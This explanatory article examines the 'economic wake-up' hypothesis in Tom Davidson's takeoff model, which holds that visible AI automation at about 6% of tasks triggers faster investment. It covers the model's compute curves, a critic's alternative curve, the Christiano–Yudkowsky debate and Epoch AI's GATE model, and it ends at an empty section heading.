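# Economic wake-up in AI forecasting: whether visible automation brings more investment and faster progress

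## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

Economic wake-up is the hypothesis that investors, companies and governments underrate the value of artificial intelligence (AI) until it visibly takes over a small but valuable share of human work. They would then increase their spending on AI much faster than before, and the extra money would bring more capable AI sooner. Forecasters use the idea to estimate when AI will match human professionals across all intellectual work, and how long the last stretch before that will take.

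Tom Davidson named the idea and was the first to put numbers on it, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He wrote the study at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The study centres on a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in which investment, automation and research reinforce one another until AI can do all cognitive work.

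### The spending loop and the research loop

The hypothesis describes a loop. As AI improves, it can take over more of the tasks that people pay for, so its value becomes visible. People with large budgets then increase their spending on AI faster than they did before. The money pays for more research and for bigger training runs, the long computations in which a system learns from data. AI then improves faster, and more of its value becomes visible.

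Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list this loop next to two in which AI does AI research. Better AI can speed up chip design, which makes computation cheaper, and it can speed up the search for better algorithms.

The spending loop depends on people's decisions, such as a board approving a data centre, a fund buying shares or a parliament voting a budget. The research loop depends on work that AI does itself. Either loop could operate without the other. Davidson imagines a world in which developers use their systems only for demonstrations. Those demonstrations could still attract investors, even though AI would be doing no research. Conversely, a laboratory could let AI do most of its research while outsiders took no notice. Its progress would speed up, but nobody else would change their budget. So AI writing code or designing experiments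 is weak evidence of wake-up, and a boom in data-centre building is weak evidence that AI can do research.

The loops would strengthen each other, and Davidson's model multiplies their effects. If rising investment doubles the people and equipment in chip research, and AI doubles what they get done, total research input rises fourfold.

AI can also increase spending on AI without changing investors' opinions of it. When automation makes the whole economy grow faster, an AI budget that stays at a constant share of the economy grows faster too. In the model, if economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

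### Tasks, and what it means to automate them

Davidson measures AI's progress by the share of cognitive tasks it could take over. A cognitive task is any part of work that a person does with the brain or could do remotely, so the measure includes parts of manual jobs. For example, it counts a plumber's work in inspecting a leak, finding the cause and deciding what to do next. Each task's weight is the share of all earnings from work in 2020 that people earned while doing it. If the world's workers earned $50 trillion that year, including $500 billion for time spent on email, email would make up 1% of tasks.

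Those round figures follow Davidson's arithmetic. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so automating 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year and automating 20% about $10 trillion. He notes that this overstates the value because many tasks have a physical part that software cannot do, but understates it because AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced.

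In Davidson's sense, AI could "readily automate" a task when three conditions hold. It must be profitable for organisations to make the engineering and workflow changes needed to automate the task. They must be able to finish those changes within a year if they make them a priority. And the world must have the computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the task.

An AI would fail the one-year condition if, for example, it could write good presentations only from a plan in an unusual format, and companies would need several years to reorganise their work around such plans. The full *Takeoff speeds report* uses email to illustrate the condition about copies. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion of similar quality before it could replace them all.

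Davidson measures what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An AI that could do a tenth of the world's office work scores 10% even if no office has installed it. That suits a forecast of capability but fits poorly with a hypothesis about what investors notice, because investors see products, revenue and demonstrations and cannot directly see what AI could do if everybody made it a priority. Davidson accepts that his measure is hard to observe. From annual AI revenue of between $10 billion and $100 billion, he inferred that AI in 2023 could not yet readily automate even 1% of tasks. But revenue tracks actual use, which can lag well behind ability.

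### Takeoff, effective compute and the gap between them

Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI, whether one system or many working together, that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Takeoff is the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. If AI reached the 20% mark in 2030 and the 100% mark in 2034, takeoff would last four years, even if people still did most office work in 2034.

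Davidson calls the 20% starting point for takeoff fairly arbitrary. He argues that a 5% mark might reflect a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. His best guess is that wake-up comes earlier, at 6% of tasks, so in his central case spending is already growing faster when takeoff begins.

He also distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about his draft, he expects impact to come more slowly than capability as long as people keep control of AI, because new technologies take time to spread, workers resist replacement and caution holds back deployment. The spending loop depends on both, since capability determines what AI could be worth and actual use brings in the revenue that developers can reinvest.

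Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26, because a developer in 2020 would have needed that many operations for the same result.

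The effective FLOP gap, which AI has to cross during takeoff, is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for all tasks than for 20% of them. If the 20% system takes 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and AGI takes 10^36, the gap is 10,000-fold. That is Davidson's best guess, though he finds anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible. Comparisons between human and chimpanzee brains suggest a small gap, because a brain only about three times larger seems to have made a great difference. But work in the economy is varied, and AI is far better suited to some tasks than to others, which suggests a large gap.

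### Where money enters

Davidson breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

**effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent**

With a budget of $100 million, 10^17 FLOP per dollar and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. Doubling any one factor doubles the result. A hundredfold increase in the budget would therefore be enough to close a hundredfold gap, even without better chips or algorithms.

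Because the factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. A quantity with a continuous growth rate *g* multiplies by e^*g* in a year, so a rate of 28% means doubling about every two and a half years. The *Takeoff speeds report* works through a case in which spending grows at 30% and the other two factors at 40% each. The total of 110% triples effective compute every year and crosses a millionfold gap in about 13 years. If spending grew at 60% instead, the total would be 140% and the crossing would take about ten years. Doubling the growth rate of the budget thus saves roughly a fifth of the time, a useful gain but much smaller than the word "surge" suggests.

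Money also raises the other two factors, but more slowly. Chip research raises computation per dollar, and research on algorithms raises software efficiency. A large budget for computation can make spending on this research worthwhile. Davidson notes that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run would do well to spend $500 billion on research that doubled what each dollar buys. But progress in his model depends on research accumulated over the years, so when a budget suddenly starts to grow faster, the full effect takes a long time to appear.

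### From a steady trend to a trigger

Davidson built on an earlier forecast from Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Transformative AI (TAI) here means AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Bio Anchors estimates how much computation it would take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020, partly by comparison with biological systems such as the human brain. It then projects the three factors forward to find the year in which the largest training run becomes big enough to produce TAI.

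In Cotra's best guess, spending on the largest run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), about $200 billion. After that it grows at 3% a year. The other two factors double at about the same early pace until they near limits of their own. Davidson worked out what these assumptions imply for the speed of progress:

| | Before spending reaches its ceiling | After |
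|---|---|---|
| Growth of dollars spent | 28% | 3% |
| Growth of computation per dollar | 28% | 28% |
| Growth of software efficiency | 28% | 28% |
| Growth of effective compute | 84% | 59% |
| Time to cross a 10,000-fold gap | 11 years | 15 years |

These spending figures follow the same curve whether AI products fail or earn trillions. They flatten just when AI might be about to bring the largest returns.

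Davidson made two large changes. He made research on chips and algorithms depend on spending, which speeds up as AGI approaches, and he let AI take over part of the research before AGI arrives. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account, traces the resulting model to Cotra's framework and to economists' models of automation, such as that of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas, though his acknowledgement doesn't name wake-up as one of them.

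In the model, human investment grows at its recent pace until the wake-up threshold is reached, then immediately starts growing faster, without a jump in the level of spending. Annual growth in the labour and equipment used in chip research, for example, rises from about 4% to about 17%. Davidson worries that leaving out a jump is too cautious for chip research, where a sudden one-off increase seems plausible to him.

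After an initial burst of growth, Davidson has the budget of the largest training run doubling about every three years, slightly slower than Cotra's early rate in Bio Anchors. But he lets it keep growing until it reaches about 1% of world GDP, roughly four times Cotra's ceiling.

### Why Davidson expected a surge

The argument for a trigger rests on the gap between AI's potential economic value and the amount invested in it. Davidson believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, and perhaps hundreds of trillions, while investment in AI at the time was in the tens of billions. He roughly estimated that in the early 2020s the market for AI chips was about $20 billion a year and spending on research into such chips was a few billion. He guessed that spending on the people who wrote the most advanced AI software was between $10 billion and $100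 billion. Even the whole semiconductor industry, most of which had little to do with AI, took in only about $550 billion.

If the potential value of AI is hundreds of times larger than the investment in it, somebody is underestimating that value. Davidson argued that the governments of powerful countries, the leaders of large technology companies and the military knew that AI mattered, but that their actions showed they greatly underestimated how much. He expected them to notice at the latest when AI produced tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much sooner, once impressive demonstrations made it plain that AI could automate large parts of cognitive work. The additional investment might then come from outside investors or from developers who reinvested their own revenue.

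The mismatch is real, but it does not prove that investors were unaware of AI's potential value. Competition may pass most of the gain to the world economy on to customers rather than to the investors who paid for it. Investors may also recognize the potential profits but hold back because they are unsure when the profits will come or which company will earn them. Davidson acknowledges that he does not model the incentives to invest, and he calls his assumptions about spending before and after wake-up "hacky". In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, investment instead depends on foresight about returns, with no wake-up trigger.

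Wake-up would appear as a departure from the earlier pace of progress, but that pace is uncertain too. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of Davidson's model, puts the growth of effective compute at about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. Most of the difference looks like a correction to the starting trend rather than a sign of wake-up, because Davidson's slides already put growth over the preceding decade at about tenfold a year.

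The hypothesis therefore depends on five questions. Is there a threshold share of automated work at which opinion turns, or does belief in AI's value spread gradually among investors? Do investors wait until they can see automation, or do they invest years ahead because they expect it, in which case much of the surge would come before the supposed trigger? How fast can spending grow when money is plentiful but the industry still has to find chips, electricity and skilled people? How much capability does the extra money buy, and how soon? And what could stop the rise: disappointing profits, a shortage that money cannot quickly relieve, or a political decision to slow down?

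## How much automation it would take for investors to notice

At each short time step, the Full Takeoff Model uses the effective compute of the largest training run to calculate the share of tasks that AI could take over. Wake-up happens when that share reaches 6%, and several growth rates then change together. People and equipment move into chip research faster, and more people join software research. Developers give the largest training run a quickly rising share of the world's chips, and they set aside more computing power for AIs that do research.

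### What 6% of tasks is worth

Automating 1% of tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year, so reaching the 6% threshold would be worth about $3 trillion a year. That is 30 to 300 times the annual AI revenue Davidson considered in 2023.

The $3 trillion is a sum of wages, and the gain to the economy could differ. The *Takeoff speeds report* also estimates the value of automation from what the replaced workers would produce in other tasks. If AI takes over 20% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 80%, each remaining task has 25% more people. If equipment increases to match, output rises by 25%. By the same reasoning, automating 6% of tasks raises output by about 6%, or $6 trillion in a $100 trillion economy. Davidson thinks allowing for physical work might halve such a figure, and allowing for AI's extra output might double it. So $3 trillion is about the right size for the benefit to everyone.

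AI companies might collect much less than the wages once paid for the work they automate, because work becomes cheap when machines can do it in abundance. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the old wages, these companies would take in $300 billion for work that used to cost $3 trillion. An investor who judged AI only by its sales would then greatly underestimate how much work it could do.

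Davidson calls 6% his "current best-guess value". He gives no reason for it in his summary, but refers readers to the interactive version of the model for the thinking behind its inputs. He discusses wake-up at more length in the report's chapter on investment. He doesn't argue for a number there either, but his views imply loose bounds. He thought that AI automation in 2023 was below 1% and that the people who mattered still underrated AI. He also thought it very likely that they would have woken up by 20% automation. These bounds are wide enough to allow 3% or 15% as well as 6%.

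### From a share of tasks to an amount of compute

The timing of the wake-up in the model depends on how much effective compute it takes to train AI for 6% of tasks. Nobody has measured this. Davidson estimates the compute required for all tasks and how much less is required for 20%, and a formula gives the rest of the curve. In his central case, all tasks take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and 20% of tasks takes 10^4 times less, or 10^32 FLOP.

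The formula divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. In the central case, each step is four-sevenths of an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.7. The requirement for 50% of tasks is four steps below the top, and 20% is seven steps below. The curve then continues downwards, with 10% at eight and a half steps, 5% at nine and a half and the very easiest tasks at ten and a half:

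**10% of tasks: 36 − 8.5 × 4/7 ≈ 31.1, so about 10^31.1 FLOP**

**5% of tasks: 36 − 9.5 × 4/7 ≈ 30.6, so about 10^30.6 FLOP**

Joining these points with straight lines on the logarithmic scale puts 6% at about 10^30.7. Wake-up therefore comes when the largest training run has about a twentieth of the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. The world must also have enough chips to run the copies, but Davidson found that this rarely limits automation in the model.

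In the model's curve, each tenfold increase in training unlocks more tasks than the one before, which he thinks is very likely because recent increases had unlocked so few. But he chose the width of the curve's lower part for convenience. The model makes the stretch from about 1% to 20% half as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%, though his best guess is that the lower stretch is at least as wide as the upper one.

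The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the compromise with an example in which AGI takes only 10^30 FLOP and the gap is still 10^4. If the lower stretch were equally wide, AI would need only about 10^22 FLOP to do 1% of tasks. Developers had already trained a system with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so AI should have been able to add far more than $500 billion a year to the economy, but its revenue was small. With the lower stretch halved, users of the model can try wide gaps and run into this problem less often.

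This choice delays wake-up. In the central case, doubling the width of the lower part of the curve would cut the requirement for 6% from 10^30.7 to about 10^29.4, a twentyfold reduction. Davidson's own view of the easy tasks therefore implies that investors should wake up earlier than they do in his model.

A critic who examined the model's code found a stranger problem: a change of mind about the hardest tasks also moves the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster decides that AI for all tasks will take 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but still thinks that 20% will take 10^32. The gap is now 10^7, so each of the seven steps grows to a full order of magnitude. The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls to 10^29.5. The critic wrote an alternative curve that avoids this:

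| Share of tasks | Central case, both curves | Harder AGI, Davidson's curve | Harder AGI, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 6% | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 | 10^30.7 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |

With Davidson's curve, the requirement for 6% automation falls tenfold and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

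A forecaster could have good reason to make such a revision. The hardest tasks might require reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly in this way, was about the same size as the early language model GPT-1 but took about 10,000 times as much computation to train. This is a reason to expect the last tasks to require a lot of computation, but not to expect AI to handle routine email any sooner.

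The formula makes the opposite error when the estimated gap shrinks. Suppose someone discovers a technique that takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them with almost no extra compute. The gap nearly vanishes, and the formula puts all tasks, including the easy ones, at about 10^32. This delays wake-up by about three years, even though the discovery matters only after AI has reached 20%.

The critic's curve defines the requirements for the easy tasks as fractions of the requirement for 20% of tasks. The requirement for 10% of tasks is about 14% of that amount, and the requirement for 5% is just under 4%. The critic chose these fractions to reproduce Davidson's central case, so the curves differ only when the assumptions change. With the harder AGI, wake-up stays where it was and takeoff lasts about 11 years, compared with about 8.6 on Davidson's curve.

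Davidson replied, in comments made before the critique was published, that if tasks are more bunched together above 20%, they should, other things being equal, be more bunched together below it too. That is reasonable if the forecaster's new evidence concerns AI in general, such as evidence that its abilities are less uneven than people had thought, but not if it concerns only the hardest tasks, as in the reinforcement learning example. The critic concedes that the alternative curve has the opposite fault, because evidence about the gap above 20% can't change the forecast for tasks below it.

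Both curves hold the 20% mark fixed, although nobody has observed AI at that level. The best evidence is about existing systems, which are at the bottom of the curve. Davidson uses some of this evidence when he runs the model thousands of times with different inputs, discarding any combination that implies AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy. This removes the cases in which the easy tasks are implausibly easy to automate, but it still allows a wide range of positions for the 6% mark.

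Davidson's report also includes a cruder calculation. He assumes that the largest AI of 2022, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, could do 1% of tasks, and that each tenfold increase in training compute doubles AI's value. He uses these assumptions to set a minimum for the training compute AI would need to do 20% of tasks. For 6% of tasks, the same assumptions give a minimum of about 10^27 FLOP, thousands of times less than the 10^30.7 in his central case.

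The exact threshold matters less. On the central curve, raising it from 3% to 15% increases the effective compute required about seventeenfold. That delays wake-up by about three years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the original interactive version, and by just over one year if it grows twelvefold, as in the later revision. The threshold is also not among the seven inputs Davidson found most important for the length of takeoff.

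### What people would actually see

Davidson thinks economists could estimate the share of tasks that AI could readily automate by listing the tasks people do, along with their pay, and asking whether AI could do each one. But he admits that the estimate would involve many arbitrary judgements.

He also mentions a more direct milestone for recognition, the first AI that makes more than 30% of world leaders realise that AI will be transformative. His framework cannot forecast this until someone translates it into a quantity the model calculates, such as a share of tasks. The 6% threshold is in effect such a translation, and how good it is depends on what convinces people.

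Technology executives, investors, governments and militaries would see different evidence of automation. Executives at AI developers can watch AI take over work in their own offices, which may happen early. In Davidson's model, research on chips and software is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that could do 20% of all tasks might already do 40% of the tasks in that research. Outside investors mostly see products and financial accounts. A military might respond to a single ability, such as breaking into computer networks, even if the work it automates accounts for a tiny share of the world's wages.

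Davidson thinks demonstrations are the most likely trigger. They come early, because a developer can show what a system does before any customer has bought it. But a system may do a task well in a demonstration and still be too unreliable for everyday work, or need inputs that no office has ready. The timing also depends partly on developers, because, as Davidson notes, making training runs much bigger straight away might itself cause wake-up.

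Benchmark results, the scores of AI systems on standard tests, also come early, but they are a poor guide to the share of tasks AI can automate. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites an extrapolation by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which language models need four or five orders of magnitude more compute to pass 90% on the hardest of a set of tests than on the easiest. Davidson expects a wider spread in real work, because researchers pick tests that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while the economy contains work of every kind. Models could therefore do well on nearly all the popular tests and still be unable to do much of what people are paid for.

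Revenue is harder to dismiss, and its growth can surprise even people who follow AI closely. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a forecaster recalled predicting that the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in about a decade. He now expected them to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Even $100 billion is only a thirtieth of the value of 6% of tasks, but revenue on that scale could change investors' minds long before AI reached the model's threshold.

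Davidson doesn't say whether the extra money would come from outside investors or from developers' own revenue, but the source affects how much spending can rise. Developers that earned $300 billion in revenue and reinvested half would have $150 billion to spend, but only after customers had adopted their products. Outside investors persuaded by a demonstration could put in far more than current sales would pay for, and sooner.

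Job losses would be a weak signal if AI automated 6% of tasks. The model has none, because workers move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones. In reality some people would lose their jobs, but automating 6% of tasks need not eliminate 6% of jobs. Davidson cites work by Brynjolfsson which found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but few consist entirely of them. If AI took over 6% of everyone's work, it would save each person just under half an hour in an eight-hour day, which employment statistics might hardly show.

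Investors would easily notice the same 6% if it were concentrated in a few occupations, such as driving. But they might conclude only that self-driving vehicles were a good business, and invest in fleets rather than in bigger training runs for general-purpose AI. Davidson avoided starting takeoff at 5% because he was worried about such one-off successes, yet his threshold for wake-up is only slightly higher.

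The pace of automation would also affect what people notice. By the arithmetic above, automating 6% of tasks raises output by about 6%. Spread over 30 years, that adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would notice. Over three years, it adds about two points. Davidson similarly argues that past automation transformed most work without explosive growth because it took centuries. But his trigger depends only on the share that AI has reached, not on how fast it got there.

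### Ability, adoption and revenue

AI can be able to do 6% of the work years before it actually does that much, and revenue may come later still. Under Davidson's one-year condition, organisations make the change a priority, but most have other priorities. Suppose AI could process insurance claims reliably in 2030. Some insurers might not switch until 2034 because they were waiting for a regulator's approval or for an old computer system to need replacing. If the developers first charged low prices to win customers, their income might not peak until several years after that.

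Adoption could also come late and suddenly. The report illustrates this with an economy built from 100 basic tasks. Every larger piece of work requires 90 of them, and because splitting work between people and machines is awkward, nobody uses AI for a piece until it can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the basic tasks one at a time in random order, most of the larger pieces reach that point when it has learned nearly 90 of the 100. Observers see almost no automation until then, even though AI can already do most of the basic tasks, and see it almost everywhere afterward.

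The model leaves out these delays, so its investors respond to an ability as soon as it exists. Davidson finds it plausible that AI will be able to overpower humanity before it adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy. If investors waited until AI was producing $3 trillion a year, much of takeoff might be over before they woke up. For wake-up to come as early as it does in the model, they would have to respond to demonstrations or much smaller revenues. The 6% is then best read as a level of ability at which such evidence becomes convincing, and most of the automation it refers to might not yet be visible.

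### One switch or a gradual change of mind

People had already begun to recognise AI's importance when Davidson published his study. In May 2023 Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, remarked that it had become apparent to people across society who had hardly paid attention until recently. Davidson put automation by AI at below 1% of tasks at the time. Attention does not always lead to investment, but this change in opinion probably affected some budgets before AI reached 6% of tasks.

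In each simulation of the model, everyone wakes up at the same moment. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* shows a spread of possible years for wake-up, which can make the change look more gradual, but the spread comes from running many simulations with different inputs. It represents uncertainty about the date of the switch, not some people being convinced years before others.

Wake-up is a single switch, but it mostly changes growth rates, so most of its effects build gradually, which makes the switch less crude. When growth in chip research spending rises from 4% to 17% a year, spending is about 14% higher after one year than it would have been, and nearly double after five. Someone looking at annual figures might take some time to notice the change. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run is an exception, because it roughly triples each year after wake-up.

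The simplification also barely affects Davidson's main result, the time AI takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to 100%. As long as nearly everyone has woken up by 20%, it hardly matters whether they did so together at 6% or one after another between 1% and 15%. Whether wake-up is sudden or gradual matters more for when AI reaches 20%, and for anyone trying to recognise wake-up as it happens.

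A gradual version would give each group its own threshold. AI developers might speed up their spending when AI could do 1% of tasks, outside investors at 3%, chipmakers at 6% and governments at 15%. On the central curve, effective compute grows almost thirtyfold between the first threshold and the last, which takes between three and four years at 2.5-fold growth a year. Groups could also respond to different signals, with developers watching their own laboratories and investors watching revenue. Those who anticipated the value of automation would not need to wait for a threshold.

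Total spending would then grow at an average of the groups' rates, weighted by the size of their budgets:

**growth of total spending = sum over groups of (share of total budget × growth rate of that budget)**

Suppose two groups spend equal amounts on chip research, and only one of them has woken up. The first group's budget grows at 17% a year and the second's at 4%, so total spending initially grows at 10.5%. After ten years the first group accounts for nearly four-fifths of the spending, and the total grows at about 14%, even though nobody in the second group has changed their mind. A small number of early believers could produce a long, smooth acceleration with no obvious turning point.

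They would also help AI reach the later thresholds sooner. Money that arrives when AI can do 1% of tasks helps pay for systems that can do 3%, and seeing those systems leads the next group of investors to put money in. In Davidson's version, investment continues at its old pace until AI can do 6% of tasks, so this loop cannot start before then.

A gradual version of the model could also allow recognition to fall. In the model as it stands, the share of tasks that AI could do never falls, so investors who wake up stay awake. Real investors can change their minds after a few years of disappointing profits, even while AI's abilities continue to improve.

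## Whether investors act before the value is visible

Investors with foresight would invest in AI while it was still of little use, because they expected it to become valuable. Spending would already be high when automation reached 6% of tasks, or any other threshold, so crossing that threshold would change little.

The potential profits are large enough to make early investment attractive. Suppose AI companies will make $300 billion a year in profit, starting ten years from now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those profits are worth about $1.2 trillion today. An investor who sees only a one-in-three chance of them should still value them at about $400 billion.

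Investors who expect AI to earn large profits in ten years have a good reason to buy shares in AI companies but a weaker reason to build data centres now, because today's chips will be obsolete by then. Building early is worthwhile only if it brings the profits forward or wins a larger share of them. Waiting also saves money, since at the rates Cotra assumed for chips and algorithms together, the cost of a given amount of effective compute falls fourfold every two and a half years. A training run that would cost $64 trillion now would cost $4 trillion in five years and $1 trillion in seven and a half. If the result were worth $2 trillion to its owner, nobody would pay for the run in the first six years, however clearly they foresaw what it would do. Spending could therefore rise suddenly when the cost fell below that value, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

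### Christiano and Yudkowsky on neglected profits

The debate about investors' foresight began before Davidson's model. The best-known disagreement is between Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. So he expected AI to transform the economy some time before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

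Christiano reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would be worth almost as much. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could only transform the world, and earn enormous profits for half a year. This would fail to happen only if every investor missed the opportunity.

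In conversations with Yudkowsky, published in 2021, Christiano guessed that AI research cost about $10 billion a year and hardware research about $100 billion. He expected people to spend trillions before the decisive systems arrived, largely in the hope of future profit. But he doubted that spending would jump suddenly. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

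Christiano thought past jumps in AI progress happened because the problems had been neglected. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, improved quickly because a large team took over a problem that had attracted very little investment. By the time AI could transform the economy, Christiano thought, so many people would be spending so much on it that no gains of that kind would be left. Davidson's wake-up is a mild version of what Christiano considered unlikely, because it raises the growth rate of spending but not its level.

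Yudkowsky thought this gave investors too much credit. While the two were talking, share prices were falling on news about Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer whose troubles he had been reading about for weeks. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis. He argued that if prices lag in markets that almost anyone can enter, there is little reason to expect timely investment in AI, where far fewer people can take part. Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down by 2.5% over the two weeks before it fell another 1.5% in a few days. Some investors had apparently acted early and others late, so the episode is weak evidence for either view.

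Yudkowsky had a better argument, which doesn't require investors to be slow. The AI systems that come just before the decisive one might earn very little. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless. Regulation can keep a useful system off the market for years, and competition can keep its maker's income far below the system's value to customers. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, which produces almost nothing just below the critical point and a growing chain reaction just above it. If AI is like that, there will be no large profits for investors to notice until very late.

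Yudkowsky also remarked that a slightly weaker AI might not produce the exciting result that leads a board to put $100 million into scaling it up. The board's decision would be a small-scale example of economic wake-up. In his view, it could come when the decisive system is already close, leaving the rest of the economy no time to respond.

Christiano's argument is also hard to combine with an early date for AGI. If AGI were to arrive in 2030, after a four-year doubling of world output, growth in 2026 should already be several times its usual rate of about 3%, and it isn't. Anyone who expects AGI that soon has to accept that investors have missed large profits, or that the profits were out of reach. Christiano allowed for this possibility, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

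Investors who foresee a boom also have to work out which companies will gain from it. Christiano foresaw the investment but misjudged Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and one of the companies that gained most. In 2021 he thought Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and he expected competitors to erode that margin. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) called the quarter the most profitable in the history of capitalism.

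### GATE and the spending that foresight would justify

*GATE* gives an idea of how much investors with perfect foresight might spend. An imaginary planner runs the world economy in the model and decides how to use each year's output:

**output = consumption + computing equipment + research on chips and algorithms + other capital**

Equipment and research together determine how much effective compute the world has. The planner uses some of it to train AI and the rest to run it. More training extends the range of tasks AI can do, and more running capacity supplies more "digital workers" to do them. These workers, together with people and ordinary capital, produce the next year's output, which the planner then divides up. Building equipment very quickly costs extra, which discourages the planner from building it all at once.

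The planner chooses the whole path of investment at once to maximize the discounted value of people's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner also knows how much compute is needed to automate tasks and that every task will eventually be automated. Even when AI can do hardly anything, the planner already takes into account what it will be worth when it can do everything.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute the resulting investment largely to the world's wage bill of about $50 trillion a year. Suppose full automation would arrive in ten years and then add $50 trillion a year to output. Bringing it forward by one year would gain one year of that extra output, worth about $31 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%. Spending $25 trillion now to bring it forward by ten months would therefore be worthwhile.

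The recommended investment for 2025 in the simulation is $25 trillion. That is 24% of world output, close to total world investment in all kinds of capital, and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. At the launch of *GATE* three months earlier, Epoch AI had put the share to be invested immediately at 20% and described it as unrealistic.

Two optional additions make the planner more cautious. The first lets the planner ignore part of the benefit of research, as a company would if competitors could copy its discoveries. On its own, this barely changes investment in 2025. The second makes the planner uncertain about what AI can achieve, with even odds that automation stops at 30% of tasks or continues to 100%. With both additions, initial investment falls but is still about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

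Actual AI investment in 2025 was in the hundreds of billions. Potlogea and Ho consider several reasons for the gap. Investors may expect regulators to obstruct AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They may be unsure what it will cost to automate work that needs robots. They may dislike gambles with unknown odds, assume life will go on as before, or follow one another. Potlogea and Ho also accept that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see. They can't identify the main cause, but they treat the result as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

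The standard simulation is not strong evidence, because it also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner invests so much because of growth on that scale, so anyone who rejects the growth should also reject much of the investment. Adding frictions only partly solves this problem. With both additions, and a third that stops workers from moving to other tasks, output still grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks.

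The economist Ben Golub raised a different problem in a review that Epoch AI published. He admired GATE's treatment of technology, in which better chips improve only new equipment while better algorithms improve every machine already in place. But GATE has a planner choose how much to invest, and a market would choose the same amount if markets were complete and research affected only those who paid for it. AI research spreads useful knowledge to others, and it also creates dangers, such as the loss of control over weapons, that developers have little reason to consider. Golub therefore doubts that companies necessarily do too little of it. Where the winner takes most of the market, they might even do more than the planner would, because each wants a better chance at the monopoly.

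Golub also questioned GATE's assumption that the degree to which people and AI depend on each other's work stays fixed. An AI that now helps experienced staff by doing routine tasks might later supervise or replace them. The returns on early investment would then differ over time from those the planner foresees.

His point about races makes it harder to recognise wake-up from spending alone. A company may build data centres because it fears losing the race to a rival, even while doubting that the industry as a whole will recover its money. Its budget would look the same as that of a company convinced that AI will soon do most of the world's work.

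### Why belief in AI should raise interest rates

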